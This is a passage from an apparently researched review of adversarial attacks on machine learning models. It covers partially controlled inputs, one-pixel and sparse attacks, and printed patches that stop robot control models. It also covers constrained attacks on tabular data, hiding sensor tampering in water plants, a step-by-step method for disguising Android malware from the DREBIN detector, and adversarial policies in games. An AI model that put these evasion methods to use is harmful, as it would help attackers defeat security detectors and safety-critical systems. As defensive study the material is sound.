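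An attacker who controls fewer pixels has to change each one more, and the valid range of pixel values limits how far this can go. If an attack that controls every pixel needs to change each by 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, an attack that controls 1% of them would need changes of about 800, which is far outside the range.

### Tests on neural networks

Neural networks aren't linear, so Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule with PGD on three image classifiers: a small network for MNIST digits, a medium-sized one for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photos in ten classes) and a large one for ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random set of coordinates that PGD could change, ran 16 steps, and recorded whether the network misclassified the altered image. They repeated this for many combinations of budget and mask size, and used 10,000 images for ImageNet.

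The curve of attack success against budget was different for each mask size. When the researchers multiplied the budget by d/n for the maximum norm, or by √(d/n) for the Euclidean norm, the curves almost coincided on all three datasets. A developer could therefore estimate how often an attacker who can change only 50 of a model's 500 inputs would succeed by running an ordinary attack on all 500 with a tenth of the maximum-norm budget.

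With some standard step sizes, PGD's perturbation never grew large enough to use the whole budget, which would have made the attacks look weaker than they were. The team therefore derived step sizes from the number of steps and, for the maximum norm, the size of the mask.

Godfrey and colleagues also found that success drops significantly only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the coordinates. This is consistent with their rule that a maximum-norm attack needs ten times the budget at 10% control, because success can't go above 100%. An attacker whose budget is far larger than a full attack needs can lose nine tenths of the effect and still fool the network on nearly every image, but if the budget is only just enough, losing half of the coordinates already lowers success. The 10% figure therefore depends on the budget and is not a safe limit.

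The rule fails for sum budgets. There 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that the attacker loses nothing, however small the mask. In fact, the attacker loses nothing only if the mask includes the coordinate with the largest weight, because the best attack changes only that coordinate. In the four-weight model, the attacker loses nothing with the three pairs that include coordinate 4. With the other three pairs, the largest weight available is 3 or 2.

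With thousands of coordinates, even a small mask will probably contain some large weight. Godfrey and colleagues estimated the loss by treating the weights as draws from a bell curve. Their estimate implies that an attacker who controls 1% of an ImageNet picture needs only about a third more budget than one who controls all of it. On MNIST, the estimate did reasonably well for the smallest masks but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which suggests that PGD failed to find the best perturbation, so how much an attack loses under the sum norm remains unsettled.

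An earlier paper, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), measures the Euclidean distance an image must move to cross the decision boundary when it can move only within a random subspace. It proves that for a linear classifier this distance is very likely to be close to √(n/d) times the unrestricted distance, where n is the dimension of the input and d is the dimension of the subspace. It also proves that about the same holds for other classifiers if the boundary is flat enough. A smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary, because the attacker travels further before reaching it.

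They then checked four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The ratio varied a lot between individual MNIST images at the smallest subspace size, where the attacker has only about eight dimensions and chance matters more.

The two studies support each other but measure different things. Fawzi and colleagues looked for the smallest change that moves each image across the decision boundary, in one norm. Godfrey and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget and counted how many attacks succeeded, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. They also showed that how much an attack weakens when it can change only some coordinates depends on the norm.

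Both used only image classifiers, but *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found a similar trade-off in a language model, Pythia-1.4B. The attacker controlled some fraction of the model's internal values for each of a number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The strength of the attack depended on that fraction multiplied by the number of tokens, so controlling a quarter of the values for four tokens worked as well as controlling all of them for one. All 12 set-ups in the comparison fitted the predicted line.

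It is less clear why the linear rule works so well for networks. Godfrey and colleagues take it as support for the view that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly near each input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the total number of pixels, by shrinking the same pictures to a range of resolutions, and let the attacker change all of them. Attacks became steadily easier as the number of pixels grew. But the pictures didn't satisfy the assumptions of the usual geometric explanations, and the paper leaves open whether the effect comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

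### When the coordinates aren't random

The coordinates a real attacker can change are rarely random. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) showed in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that, for Euclidean budgets, the number of dimensions the attacker controls matters less than how closely the attacker's subspace aligns with the gradient. They measure alignment by scaling the gradient to length 1 and taking the length of its projection onto that subspace, which is between 0 and 1. For a mask, this is the square root of the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from the changeable coordinates. For a linear model, the required budget is the full-control budget divided by the alignment.

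In the four-weight model, coordinates 1 and 4 have 25 of the 30 units of squared weight. Their alignment is 0.91, so an attacker who can change only those two needs 10% more budget than one with full control. An attacker limited to coordinates 2 and 3, which have the other 5 units, needs 2.4 times the full-control budget. If all the weights in the mask were zero, the alignment would be zero and no budget would help, even though the attacker could still compute the gradient.

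Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace "adversarially viable" if its alignment is at least some value α for most inputs. They prove that an attack within such a subspace fools the model on nearly all inputs close enough to the boundary, provided the gradients are large enough and change slowly enough. An input is close enough if its distance to the boundary, estimated from the gradient, is less than α/2 times the budget. A random subspace with d of n dimensions has an alignment of about √(d/n), which gives the same square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues found.

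An attacker who can choose the subspace does better by picking directions that the gradients of many inputs share. If a few directions account for most of the gradients, controlling only those directions can be almost as effective as controlling the whole input. The universal perturbations of the previous section are the extreme case, where the subspace has one dimension. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) offers a proof that adversarial perturbations tend to have low rank, meaning that combinations of a few basic patterns can produce them.

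Those directions usually involve every pixel, so they don't help an attacker who can change only a few. Such an attacker needs the large slopes to be concentrated in a few coordinates. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) found this in images of handwritten characters, where the large slopes were concentrated in a small set of features that stayed in much the same place from one image to the next. An FGSM attack on those features alone was nearly as effective as one on all of them. A defender who relies on the rule for random masks would therefore underestimate an attacker who can choose coordinates like these.

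### Changing a few pixels a lot

Some attackers can change only a few pixels, but they can choose which ones and set each to any colour. The budget is the number of pixels changed.

The best-known example is the attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which changes a single pixel without using gradients. It starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and mixes them to produce new ones for up to 100 rounds, keeping a new candidate when it works better than the one it replaces. On CIFAR-10, changing one of an image's 1,024 pixels was enough to change the answers of three networks on 23% to 35% of the images they had classified correctly.

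The choice of pixel matters much more on some networks than on others. On a noisier version of the same dataset, the search succeeded on 64% of images against the network VGG16, while changing random pixels to random colours succeeded on 16%. Against another network, the rates were closer, at 69% and 50%.

*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) points out that an attacker who changes only one pixel still needs access to all of them to find the best one. The same was true of the attack with a sum budget.

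Attacks of this kind have become much stronger since 2017. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces one called Gradient-guided Random Search, with these results:

| Model | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 5 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 2% | 58.0% |
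| Standard ImageNet network | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% |
| Standard ImageNet network | 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Standard ImageNet network | 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

An attack that changes only a tenth of a percent of the pixels would need a thousand times the maximum-norm budget under the rule for random masks. The attack succeeds anyway because the attacker chooses the pixels separately for each image and can set them to any valid value.

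However, the gradient is less reliable when an attack changes so few pixels, because it describes the effect of a small change to each pixel, and turning a pixel from dark to bright is a large one. On ImageNet networks, the paper found almost no positive correlation, and sometimes a negative one, between the gain the gradient predicted from changing another pixel and the actual gain. On two networks trained to resist attacks, changing the pixels with the highest predicted gain moved the image away from the decision boundary on average.

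Gradient-guided Random Search deals with this by using the gradient only to suggest changes. It starts with a random set of pixels. At each step, it proposes replacing some of them with others, favouring those with promising slopes but leaving a lot to chance. It sets each new pixel to the darkest or brightest value in each colour channel, according to the sign of the slope, then runs the model and keeps the replacement only if it helped. When the attack accepted every proposal, as an ordinary gradient attack would, it failed on between 9 and 29 percentage points more of the images.

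A tight limit on how many pixels an attacker can change reduces the gain, and it can also force changes so large that the gradient at the starting point predicts their effect poorly. The attacker then has to check each change by running the model.

### Patches

A patch is a small region whose content the attacker can choose freely. Patches suit physical attacks because an attacker can print one and put it where a camera will see it. For instance, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who can't change a robot's software or instructions but can place a single patch in the robot's field of view to make it carry out a chosen action.

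If M is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, p is the patch, and x is the original image, the model receives (1 − M) · x + M · p, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The patch replaces the original pixels instead of adding to them. Because the region is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to choose which pixels to change, and can adjust the patch in small steps, computing a new gradient after each one.

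Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, used such a patch against world action models, which control robots and learn to predict how a scene will change along with the robot's actions. The attacker knows only the visual encoder, a publicly available component that turns camera images into lists of numbers for the rest of the model. They ran 500 gradient steps on six images from one task to find the patch that changed the encoder's output the most, then used the same patch on all the other tasks.

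The patch covered about 6.5% of the camera input. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin.

| Model and tasks | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, 40 LIBERO tasks | 97.7% | 81.5% | 0% |
| DreamWAM (two versions), 40 LIBERO tasks | 97.5% and 97.7% | 84.6% and 86.1% | 1.5% and 1.0% |
| FastWAM, 50 RoboTwin tasks | 90.9% | 79.2% | 0% |
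| Motus, 50 RoboTwin tasks | 86.6% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

The random patch hides the same part of the view, so most of the damage comes from the content of the optimized patch. When a real robot arm had to put a banana in a bowl, the optimized patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%, with 50 attempts in each condition.

Under the rule for random masks, an attacker who controls 6.5% of the image would need about 15 times the maximum-norm budget. An attack that needs changes of 8 out of 255 across the whole image would then need changes of about 120, which is still within a pixel's range. The comparison is loose, because the rule is for random masks on classifiers and this attack used a patch on a robot, but it makes it less surprising that a patch this size can be enough.

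A small increase in patch size made the attack much stronger. FastWAM's success rate on the LIBERO tasks was 65.6% with an adversarial patch covering 3.35% of the input, but 3.9% with one covering 3.96%. Random patches of the same two sizes made almost no difference, with success rates of 90.8% and 89.3%.

Lu and colleagues traced how an attack confined to a small patch can disturb the encoding of a whole image. The encoder contains an attention layer, which lets each part of the image draw on information from every other part. Before this layer, less than 1% of the change in the internal values (measured by its squared size) lay outside the patch. The figure rose to 71% after the layer and 79% in the encoder's final output, compared with about 1% for a random patch. Resetting the attention weights to their values without the patch removed about two-thirds of the change in the output.

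The attacker in this study also hadn't seen the images the robot would receive. That mattered little because the patch shifted the encoder's output in nearly the same direction in every scene. The average shift over images from the original task had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 with the shifts in new scenes, where 1 means the same direction.

The patch's position mattered much more. Lu and colleagues could reduce FastWAM's success rate to zero with a patch computed for any of the image's four corners. But when they moved the upper-left patch to another corner without recomputing it, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of attempts, about as often as with a random patch. An attacker using this method doesn't need to see the scene but must know where in the image the patch will appear.

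## What if the input's features are tied together or can only be changed indirectly?

An attacker designing a patch can use any colours, because a pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours. In many other inputs, the features depend on each other. A record of a network connection, for example, might list the packets sent, the packets received and the total. If an attacker changes one of these numbers without adjusting the others, the record describes a connection that can't exist. A standard gradient attack routinely produces such impossible records, because it chooses a direction for each coordinate separately.

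*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules for tabular data into four types. Some features are fixed, and others have to stay within a range, as when a packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes. Some have to be whole numbers or come from a list of categories. Others depend on each other, as when a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it. Experiments with such data usually count an attack as a failure if the altered input breaks a rule, even when it fools the model.

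### A total and its two parts

Suppose a connection has 10 packets in total, 6 sent and 4 received. The slopes of the model's loss are 2 for the total, 1 for packets sent and −3 for packets received, and the attacker may change each number by at most 1. FGSM raises the first two numbers and lowers the third, which gives a total of 11, with 7 sent and 3 received. No real connection can have these counts, because 7 and 3 add up to 10.

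The simplest repair is another projection, this time onto the nearest row that obeys the rule. If the rule has the form a·x = b, the nearest such row is

x − ((a·x − b) / ‖a‖²) · a,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Here a is (1, −1, −1) and b is 0. The total is 1 too large and ‖a‖² is 3, so the projection takes a third off the total and adds a third to each part.

| Row | Total | Sent | Received | Sent + received | First-order gain |
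|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | – |
| After the FGSM step | 11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| After projection | 10.67 | 7.33 | 3.33 | 10.67 | 4.67 |
| Scaled back to fit the budget | 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Best valid row | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Projection changes the number of packets sent by 1.33, which is over the budget, so the attacker has to shrink the whole change by a quarter. The resulting row is valid but not the best available. To find the best row, the attacker should account for the rule before taking signs. Each extra packet, sent or received, adds one to the total, so the combined slope is 1 + 2 = 3 for packets sent and −3 + 2 = −1 for packets received. The attacker therefore sends one more packet and receives one fewer, which leaves the total at 10.

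The order of these operations can determine whether the attack works. If the slope for packets sent were −1 instead of 1, FGSM would produce 11, 5 and 3, and projection would return the original row. The combined slopes would be 1 and −1, so the attacker could still gain 2 by moving to 10, 7 and 3.

A linear rule like this one leaves the attacker with a usable gradient because it removes only one of the three directions in which the row could move, much like the restricted subspaces in the previous section.

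Features that must be whole numbers, such as packet counts, are harder to handle because rounding can undo the repair. If the attacker rounds the projected row to the nearest whole numbers, the result is 11, 7 and 3, the same impossible row as before.

### Curved rules and penalties

Projection is also difficult when the valid inputs don't form a convex set, meaning that a point halfway between two valid inputs may be invalid. Suppose a loan application lists debt, income and the ratio between them. The rows (10, 20, 0.5) and (30, 100, 0.3) are both valid. The row halfway between them is (20, 60, 0.4), which is invalid because 20/60 is about 0.33. With rules like this, there may be no simple formula for the nearest valid row, and several valid rows may be equally near.

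If one feature is a formula of the others, the attacker can recalculate it after each step. That doesn't work for rules such as "either A or B must be zero", because changing either feature could satisfy the rule.

A more general approach is to subtract a penalty from the loss for each broken rule:

L(θ, x + δ, y) − penalty₁(x + δ) − penalty₂(x + δ) − …

Each penalty is zero when the input satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the packet example, it could be the absolute difference between the total and the sum of the parts. The attacker then runs PGD on the new objective. This can handle nonlinear rules, but the attack may settle on an input that fools the model and still slightly breaks a rule, or on one that satisfies every rule but doesn't fool the model. The penalties also need useful gradients. For example, a penalty for fractional values pulls each feature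 towards the nearest whole number, which may be its original value.

An early attack of this kind, CPGD, performed poorly. Simonetto and colleagues built an improved version, CAPGD, which recalculates dependent features after every step, halves the step size when progress stalls, carries over some momentum, and starts from both the original input and a random point near it. They compared these attacks with MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients. It combines and mutates a population of altered inputs, favouring those that lower the model's score for the correct class, stay close to the original and satisfy the feature constraints.

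The table shows the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on the inputs an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

| Data | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| Loan applications | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Intensive-care patients | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

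CPGD's poor results are therefore weak evidence of how much protection the rules give. Removing the recalculation step from CAPGD raised TabNet's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4%, but hardly changed it on the phishing and patient data. Removing the adaptive step size raised accuracy on the patient data from 10.2% to 42.3%, so ordinary tuning of the attack mattered far more there than recalculating the tied features.

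But on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, neither gradient attack changed the accuracy of any of the five networks in the study, and giving CAPGD more steps didn't help. Although the networks have gradients, following them never led to a valid input that the model got wrong. Such inputs did exist, since MOEVA found one for every botnet record that TabNet had classified correctly.

MOEVA's search is much slower than CAPGD, taking 68 to 165 seconds on the TabNet tests where CAPGD took 4 to 8. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined the two in an attack called CAA, which tries CAPGD first and runs MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD fails.

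### When penalties adapt

A fixed penalty is hard to set because the attack can break the rule if the penalty is too small, while too large a penalty outweighs the goal of fooling the model. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule its own penalty weight, which the algorithm can raise as the attack proceeds. Each rule also has a Lagrange multiplier, a correction that builds up over the steps and lets the attack satisfy the rule without an enormous penalty. The rules can be curved but must be differentiable.

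The researchers compared their attack with plain PGD and MOEVA on five datasets, using the same Euclidean budget of 0.4. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the model and obeyed the rules. Each method had 300 steps in the short runs and 625 in the long runs, where MOEVA also had a population ten times as large.

| Data | PGD, short | Adaptive penalties, short | MOEVA, short | Adaptive penalties, long | MOEVA, long |
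|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

The gradient's main advantage here was speed. With enough computation, the search did about as well on four of the datasets and better on the loan data, where each of its steps took about six times as long.

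Nishad and colleagues also computed universal perturbations that had to obey the rules. With the same budget, a single perturbation worked on 58.3% of new network records but only 2.9% of new loan applications, probably because some of the loan rules are nonlinear. A change that keeps a total equal to the sum of its parts in one row does so in every row, but a change that keeps one applicant's debt-to-income ratio correct will usually make another's wrong. Not seeing the input may therefore weaken an attack much more when ratios tie the features together.

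### How much the model matters

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the combined attack, CAA, on five datasets and five types of neural network. The ranges below cover networks with ordinary training.

| Data | Features | Rules between features | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 28 | 9 | 66–70% | 0–54% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 93–94% | 9–58% |
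| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 31 | 72–80% | 5–61% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95–98% | 0–95% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93–99% | 93–97% |

The number of rules does not reliably predict how well a model resists attack. On the botnet data, the same 360 rules applied to every network, but accuracy fell to zero for one and didn't change for two others. The malware result is hard to interpret because the data has so many features, most of them involved in every rule. The models may be robust, or the attack may not have searched for long enough. Longer searches broke two of the botnet models that had held up better at first. For networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

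Some popular models for tabular data have no useful gradient. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, so a tiny change to an input usually leaves the output exactly the same, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, couldn't run CAPGD on XGBoost, a model built from many trees. But CAA, which includes a search, reduced XGBoost's accuracy on loans from 67.9% to 10.3%.

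The attacker can also use another model's gradient to make inputs, then transfer them to the target. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a neural network called VIME and gave the resulting loan applications to XGBoost, XGBoost's accuracy fell to 10.2%, as low as under the direct attack. A random forest, another model built from trees, was even less accurate on the transferred inputs (6.5%) than on those made for it (27.5%). Transfer worked much less well on phishing addresses, where the most effective set of transferred inputs reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 46.6%, compared with 16.3% for the direct attack.

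### Sensors in a water plant

In an industrial plant, physics ties the readings together. If a pump is running and the valve behind it is open, the flow meter should show water moving. In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and Sun (2020) studied attacks on machine learning in such systems when the physical rules are linear. Their method divides the readings into independent ones, which the attacker changes, and dependent ones, which are determined by the independent ones, as a packet total is by its parts.

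In Nishad and colleagues' tests on data from a small water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, their own method succeeded on 49.6% of new readings, compared with 10.7% for a universal perturbation from ConAML and none for a method that ignored the rules. They found a weighted sum of the readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, and required the altered readings to keep it small. They didn't use the plant's actual physical laws, which would probably rule out more of the altered readings. The attacker in these tests could also see and change every sensor.

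Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied attackers who can access only some of the sensors in *Constrained Concealment Attacks Against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, published in 2020. The attacker is already interfering with a plant and wants to hide this from a detector that has learned how the readings normally fit together. Replaying old, normal readings is a classic way to do this, but it set off more alarms unless the attacker could replace at least 95% of the features, because the replayed readings no longer matched the real ones. When the attacker instead used the learned relationships to choose false readings, changing 4 of 82 sensors in a water-distribution plant cut the share of attacks detected from 68% to 12%.

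### Network traffic that looks normal

Attackers don't always have a list of the rules. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from data which features of network traffic are safe to change. It leaves alone groups of strongly correlated features, such as the mean and maximum time between packets, and changes only the others, which were 16 of 39 features in one dataset, UNSW-NB15.

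Between these changes, a diffusion model pulls the altered record back towards plausible traffic, acting as a kind of learned projection. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, a simple intrusion detector classified 89.1% of records correctly. PGD reduced this to 16.4%, while NetDiffuser, using PGD for its changes, reduced it only to 67.5%. When the researchers added a filter meant to remove adversarial inputs, NetDiffuser became the stronger attack, with accuracy at 48.3% compared with 63.7% under PGD. The filter caught many of PGD's unnatural records but made the detector less accurate on NetDiffuser's, so part of NetDiffuser's success came from the filter's mistakes. On another dataset, CICIDS2017, the two attacks did equally well after filtering.

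Two weakly correlated features can still depend on each other. For example, the shortest packet in a connection affects the average packet length, even if the two are only weakly correlated. Kumar and colleagues judged whether the altered records were realistic by comparing their statistics with those of real traffic and inspecting some by hand. They didn't generate packets that would produce those records, which an attacker on a real network would have to do.

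### From features to real objects

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects those numbers represent, such as programs or documents. Attackers compute the gradient in the feature space, but they have to supply a real object.

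An image's features are its pixels, so changing the features is nearly the same as changing the image. If the features come from a differentiable calculation, the attacker can use backpropagation to carry the gradient back through it to the original object. Neither is true of software. A malware detector might turn an Android app into a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app asks for a certain permission or contains a certain web address. This conversion is not differentiable, and there is no general way to turn an altered list back into a working app.

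Editing the app also changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. For example, adding a function call may require importing the code that the function depends on, and that code brings its own features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the model receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. They compare this to projection, because η comes from turning the ideal perturbation into one that a real app can have. Unlike the projection in the packet example, η has no formula, and it can help or hurt the attack. Suppose a piece of code adds a feature that lowers the detector's malware score by 0.5, along with two side-effect features that raise it by 0.2 and 0.4. The edit looks useful from the gradient alone, but it raises the score by 0.1 overall.

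A successful attack in the feature space is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack on the real object. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that it becomes sufficient if the attacker can change any feature by any permitted amount without side effects, which is roughly true of images. Otherwise, the attacker has to search among the available edits, and the edited object has to keep working, look plausible to a person, and survive any automatic clean-up before it reaches the model.

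Their attack on DREBIN, a detector that adds up a weight for each feature, shows how a gradient can still guide such a search:

1. Take the 500 features that most strongly suggest a harmless app, and find real apps that contain them.
2. Cut out the code behind each feature, along with everything it needs to run.
3. Insert each piece into a minimal test app to see which features it really adds, and discard the pieces that make an app look more malicious overall.
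4. For a given piece of malware, rank the remaining pieces by how much they would lower its score, counting only features it doesn't already have.
5. Choose pieces from the top of the list until the score falls far enough, then insert them all.

The added code would run only under conditions that are never true, so it doesn't change what the malware does, but an analysis tool has difficulty detecting that the conditions are always false. The attacker still uses the weights to choose a direction, but applies them to whole edits, including their side effects.

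The researchers trained the detector on two-thirds of a set of about 170,000 apps and attacked the malware it caught in the remaining third. This gave them 5,330 apps to attack for the standard version and 4,108 for a hardened version designed to resist such attacks. Apart from apps on which the code-editing tool crashed, every modified app evaded detection. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about half an hour. The attacker had to change more features to fool the hardened detector, but by measures such as size, the modified apps looked much the same as those that evaded the standard one. The number of changed features therefore overstated how much harder the hardened detector was to fool.

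Side effects may matter less than this analysis suggests. *PAD*, a 2023 paper on malware detection, reports that they did not noticeably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on a refined set of DREBIN's features. It also cites earlier work in which attackers converted the ideal perturbation into a file as best they could. The file's features didn't match the intended ones, but it still got past malware scanners.

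### Acting in a shared world

Some attackers can't edit the model's input directly. A driver can't change the numbers inside another car's computer, but can choose how to drive in front of its cameras. The cameras record real events, so no check for impossible inputs will catch the attack. The gradient of the other car's model could show which inputs would cause errors, but not which movements would produce those inputs.

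In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied attackers that can change a victim's input only indirectly, using games between simulated humanoid robots. A policy is the rule by which a player chooses its actions. The researchers froze the victim's policy and trained an opponent to beat it by trial and error, without access to the victim's weights. In one game, the victim had to run past its opponent to a finish line. A normal opponent won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the victim fell over. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the adversarial opponent's position from it, so it had been losing because of what it saw rather than because it was physically blocked.

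The same approach works against much stronger players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, first released in 2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, even though amateurs could easily beat the adversary. The adversary could query KataGo's network but didn't use its gradients. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

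## What goes wrong when the input arrives piece by piece?

In a live stream, an attacker can never see and change the same part of the input at the same time. Someone attacking a phone call, for example, has to choose the noise for the next word before hearing it, because they can't change the word afterwards.

Gong and colleagues formally modeled this situation, designed an attack that works within that model, and tested it on spoken commands. They also mention automated trading, where an attacker may be able to manipulate tomorrow's prices but not yesterday's.

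### The rule for live attacks

Suppose the input consists of n points, x₁ to xₙ, that arrive in order, and the model gives its answer after the last one. The attacker needs some time to process what they have heard and play the noise. This is the delay, d. The perturbation at time t may then depend only on the points that arrived early enough:

δₜ = a function of x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁.

If d is 2, for example, the perturbation of the tenth point can depend on the first seven points. The attacker has no data for the first d + 1 points, so the perturbation there is zero. Under this rule, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

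Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty call this kind of rule non-anticipativity. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) applies it to perturbations of data, as Gong and colleagues do.

The rule assumes that the attacker always hears the original signal, which favors the attacker. In a real room, the attacker's microphone also picks up the attacker's own noise. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can't recover the clean speech from this mixture. Their attacker listens silently until a cut-off, waits out the delay, and then plays noise for a fixed time without learning anything more.

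Gong and colleagues describe a trade-off between observation and control. The longer an attacker waits, the more of the input they have seen and the less they can still change, until at the end they can change nothing. Someone using a universal perturbation chooses it before the input arrives, so they can change every point but have seen none of them. In a ten-point stream with no delay, an attacker who listens to three points and then commits to a plan can change only the remaining seven. The attacker can do better by choosing the perturbation for each point as late as the delay allows, rather than committing to a plan.

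### How much a live attacker can gain

The earlier formula for the value of an observation applies when the attacker sees one part of the input and then chooses the whole perturbation. In a stream, the attacker has a different observation oᵢ for each coordinate, consisting of the data seen in time to choose δᵢ.

To first order, the expected rise in the loss is the sum of E[gᵢδᵢ] over all coordinates. Since δᵢ can depend only on oᵢ, each slope gᵢ matters only through its average given oᵢ. Under a maximum-norm budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others, so the best choice is ε · sign(E[gᵢ | oᵢ]). The result is

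streaming gain = ε · Σᵢ E| E[gᵢ | oᵢ] |.

This formula is original to this report and, like the earlier one, holds only to first order. It gives the offline gain when every oᵢ contains the complete input, and the gain from a universal perturbation when every oᵢ is empty. A live attacker falls between these two cases. *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2022) studies a related problem about decisions made over several periods, using a distance that respects the order in which data arrive.

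In the x₁x₂ example from earlier, suppose x₁ arrives first and there is no delay. The attacker has to perturb x₁ without having seen x₂, which gains nothing, but has seen x₁ by the time x₂ is due. The total gain is ε, half of what an offline attacker gets. If the delay is 1, the attacker hasn't processed x₁ in time to use it in perturbing x₂, and the gain falls to zero.

Now suppose the stream begins with an extra value that the model ignores but that matches x₂ 75% of the time. The attacker can use this value to guess x₂ before perturbing x₁, and so recovers half the gain from x₁.

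| Attacker | Gain from changing x₁ | Gain from changing x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 0 | ε | ε |
| Live, with an early clue about x₂ | 0.5ε | ε | 1.5ε |
| Offline | ε | ε | 2ε |

Gong and colleagues rely on such clues. Natural speech follows stable patterns, so what a person has said so far gives some indication of what they will say next, and therefore of which perturbation will work.

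No term in the formula can be negative, so an attacker with a maximum-norm budget has no reason to wait. They can act from the beginning and make better choices as more data arrives. The trade-off returns when acting early uses something up, for example if the attacker can play only a few bursts of noise, or if the noise drowns out what they need to hear. It also returns with a Euclidean budget, because the attacker has to decide how much to use on the current point without knowing how useful it would be later.

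A longer delay hurts the attacker because it leaves more of the beginning untouched and forces them to choose every later perturbation using older information. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) tried to separate these two effects in an attack on speech recognition. They trained a network to produce noise for immediate use, played the noise with increasing delays, and adjusted the results for the shorter time under attack. The noise still caused fewer errors as the delay grew, although the decline wasn't severe. Some of that decline may come from playing the noise at a moment it wasn't designed for, since the test used the same network for every delay.

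### Where the standard attack breaks down

An attacker who tries to run PGD on a live stream faces several problems. The most basic is that line 1 of the loop needs a value for every coordinate, and future coordinates don't have values yet.

The attacker could fill in the missing part with zeros and compute a gradient anyway, but it would be the gradient for a different input. In the two-unit model from earlier, this can make every sign in the gradient wrong. Gong and colleagues similarly consider the model's confidence an unreliable guide when the model has received only part of the input.

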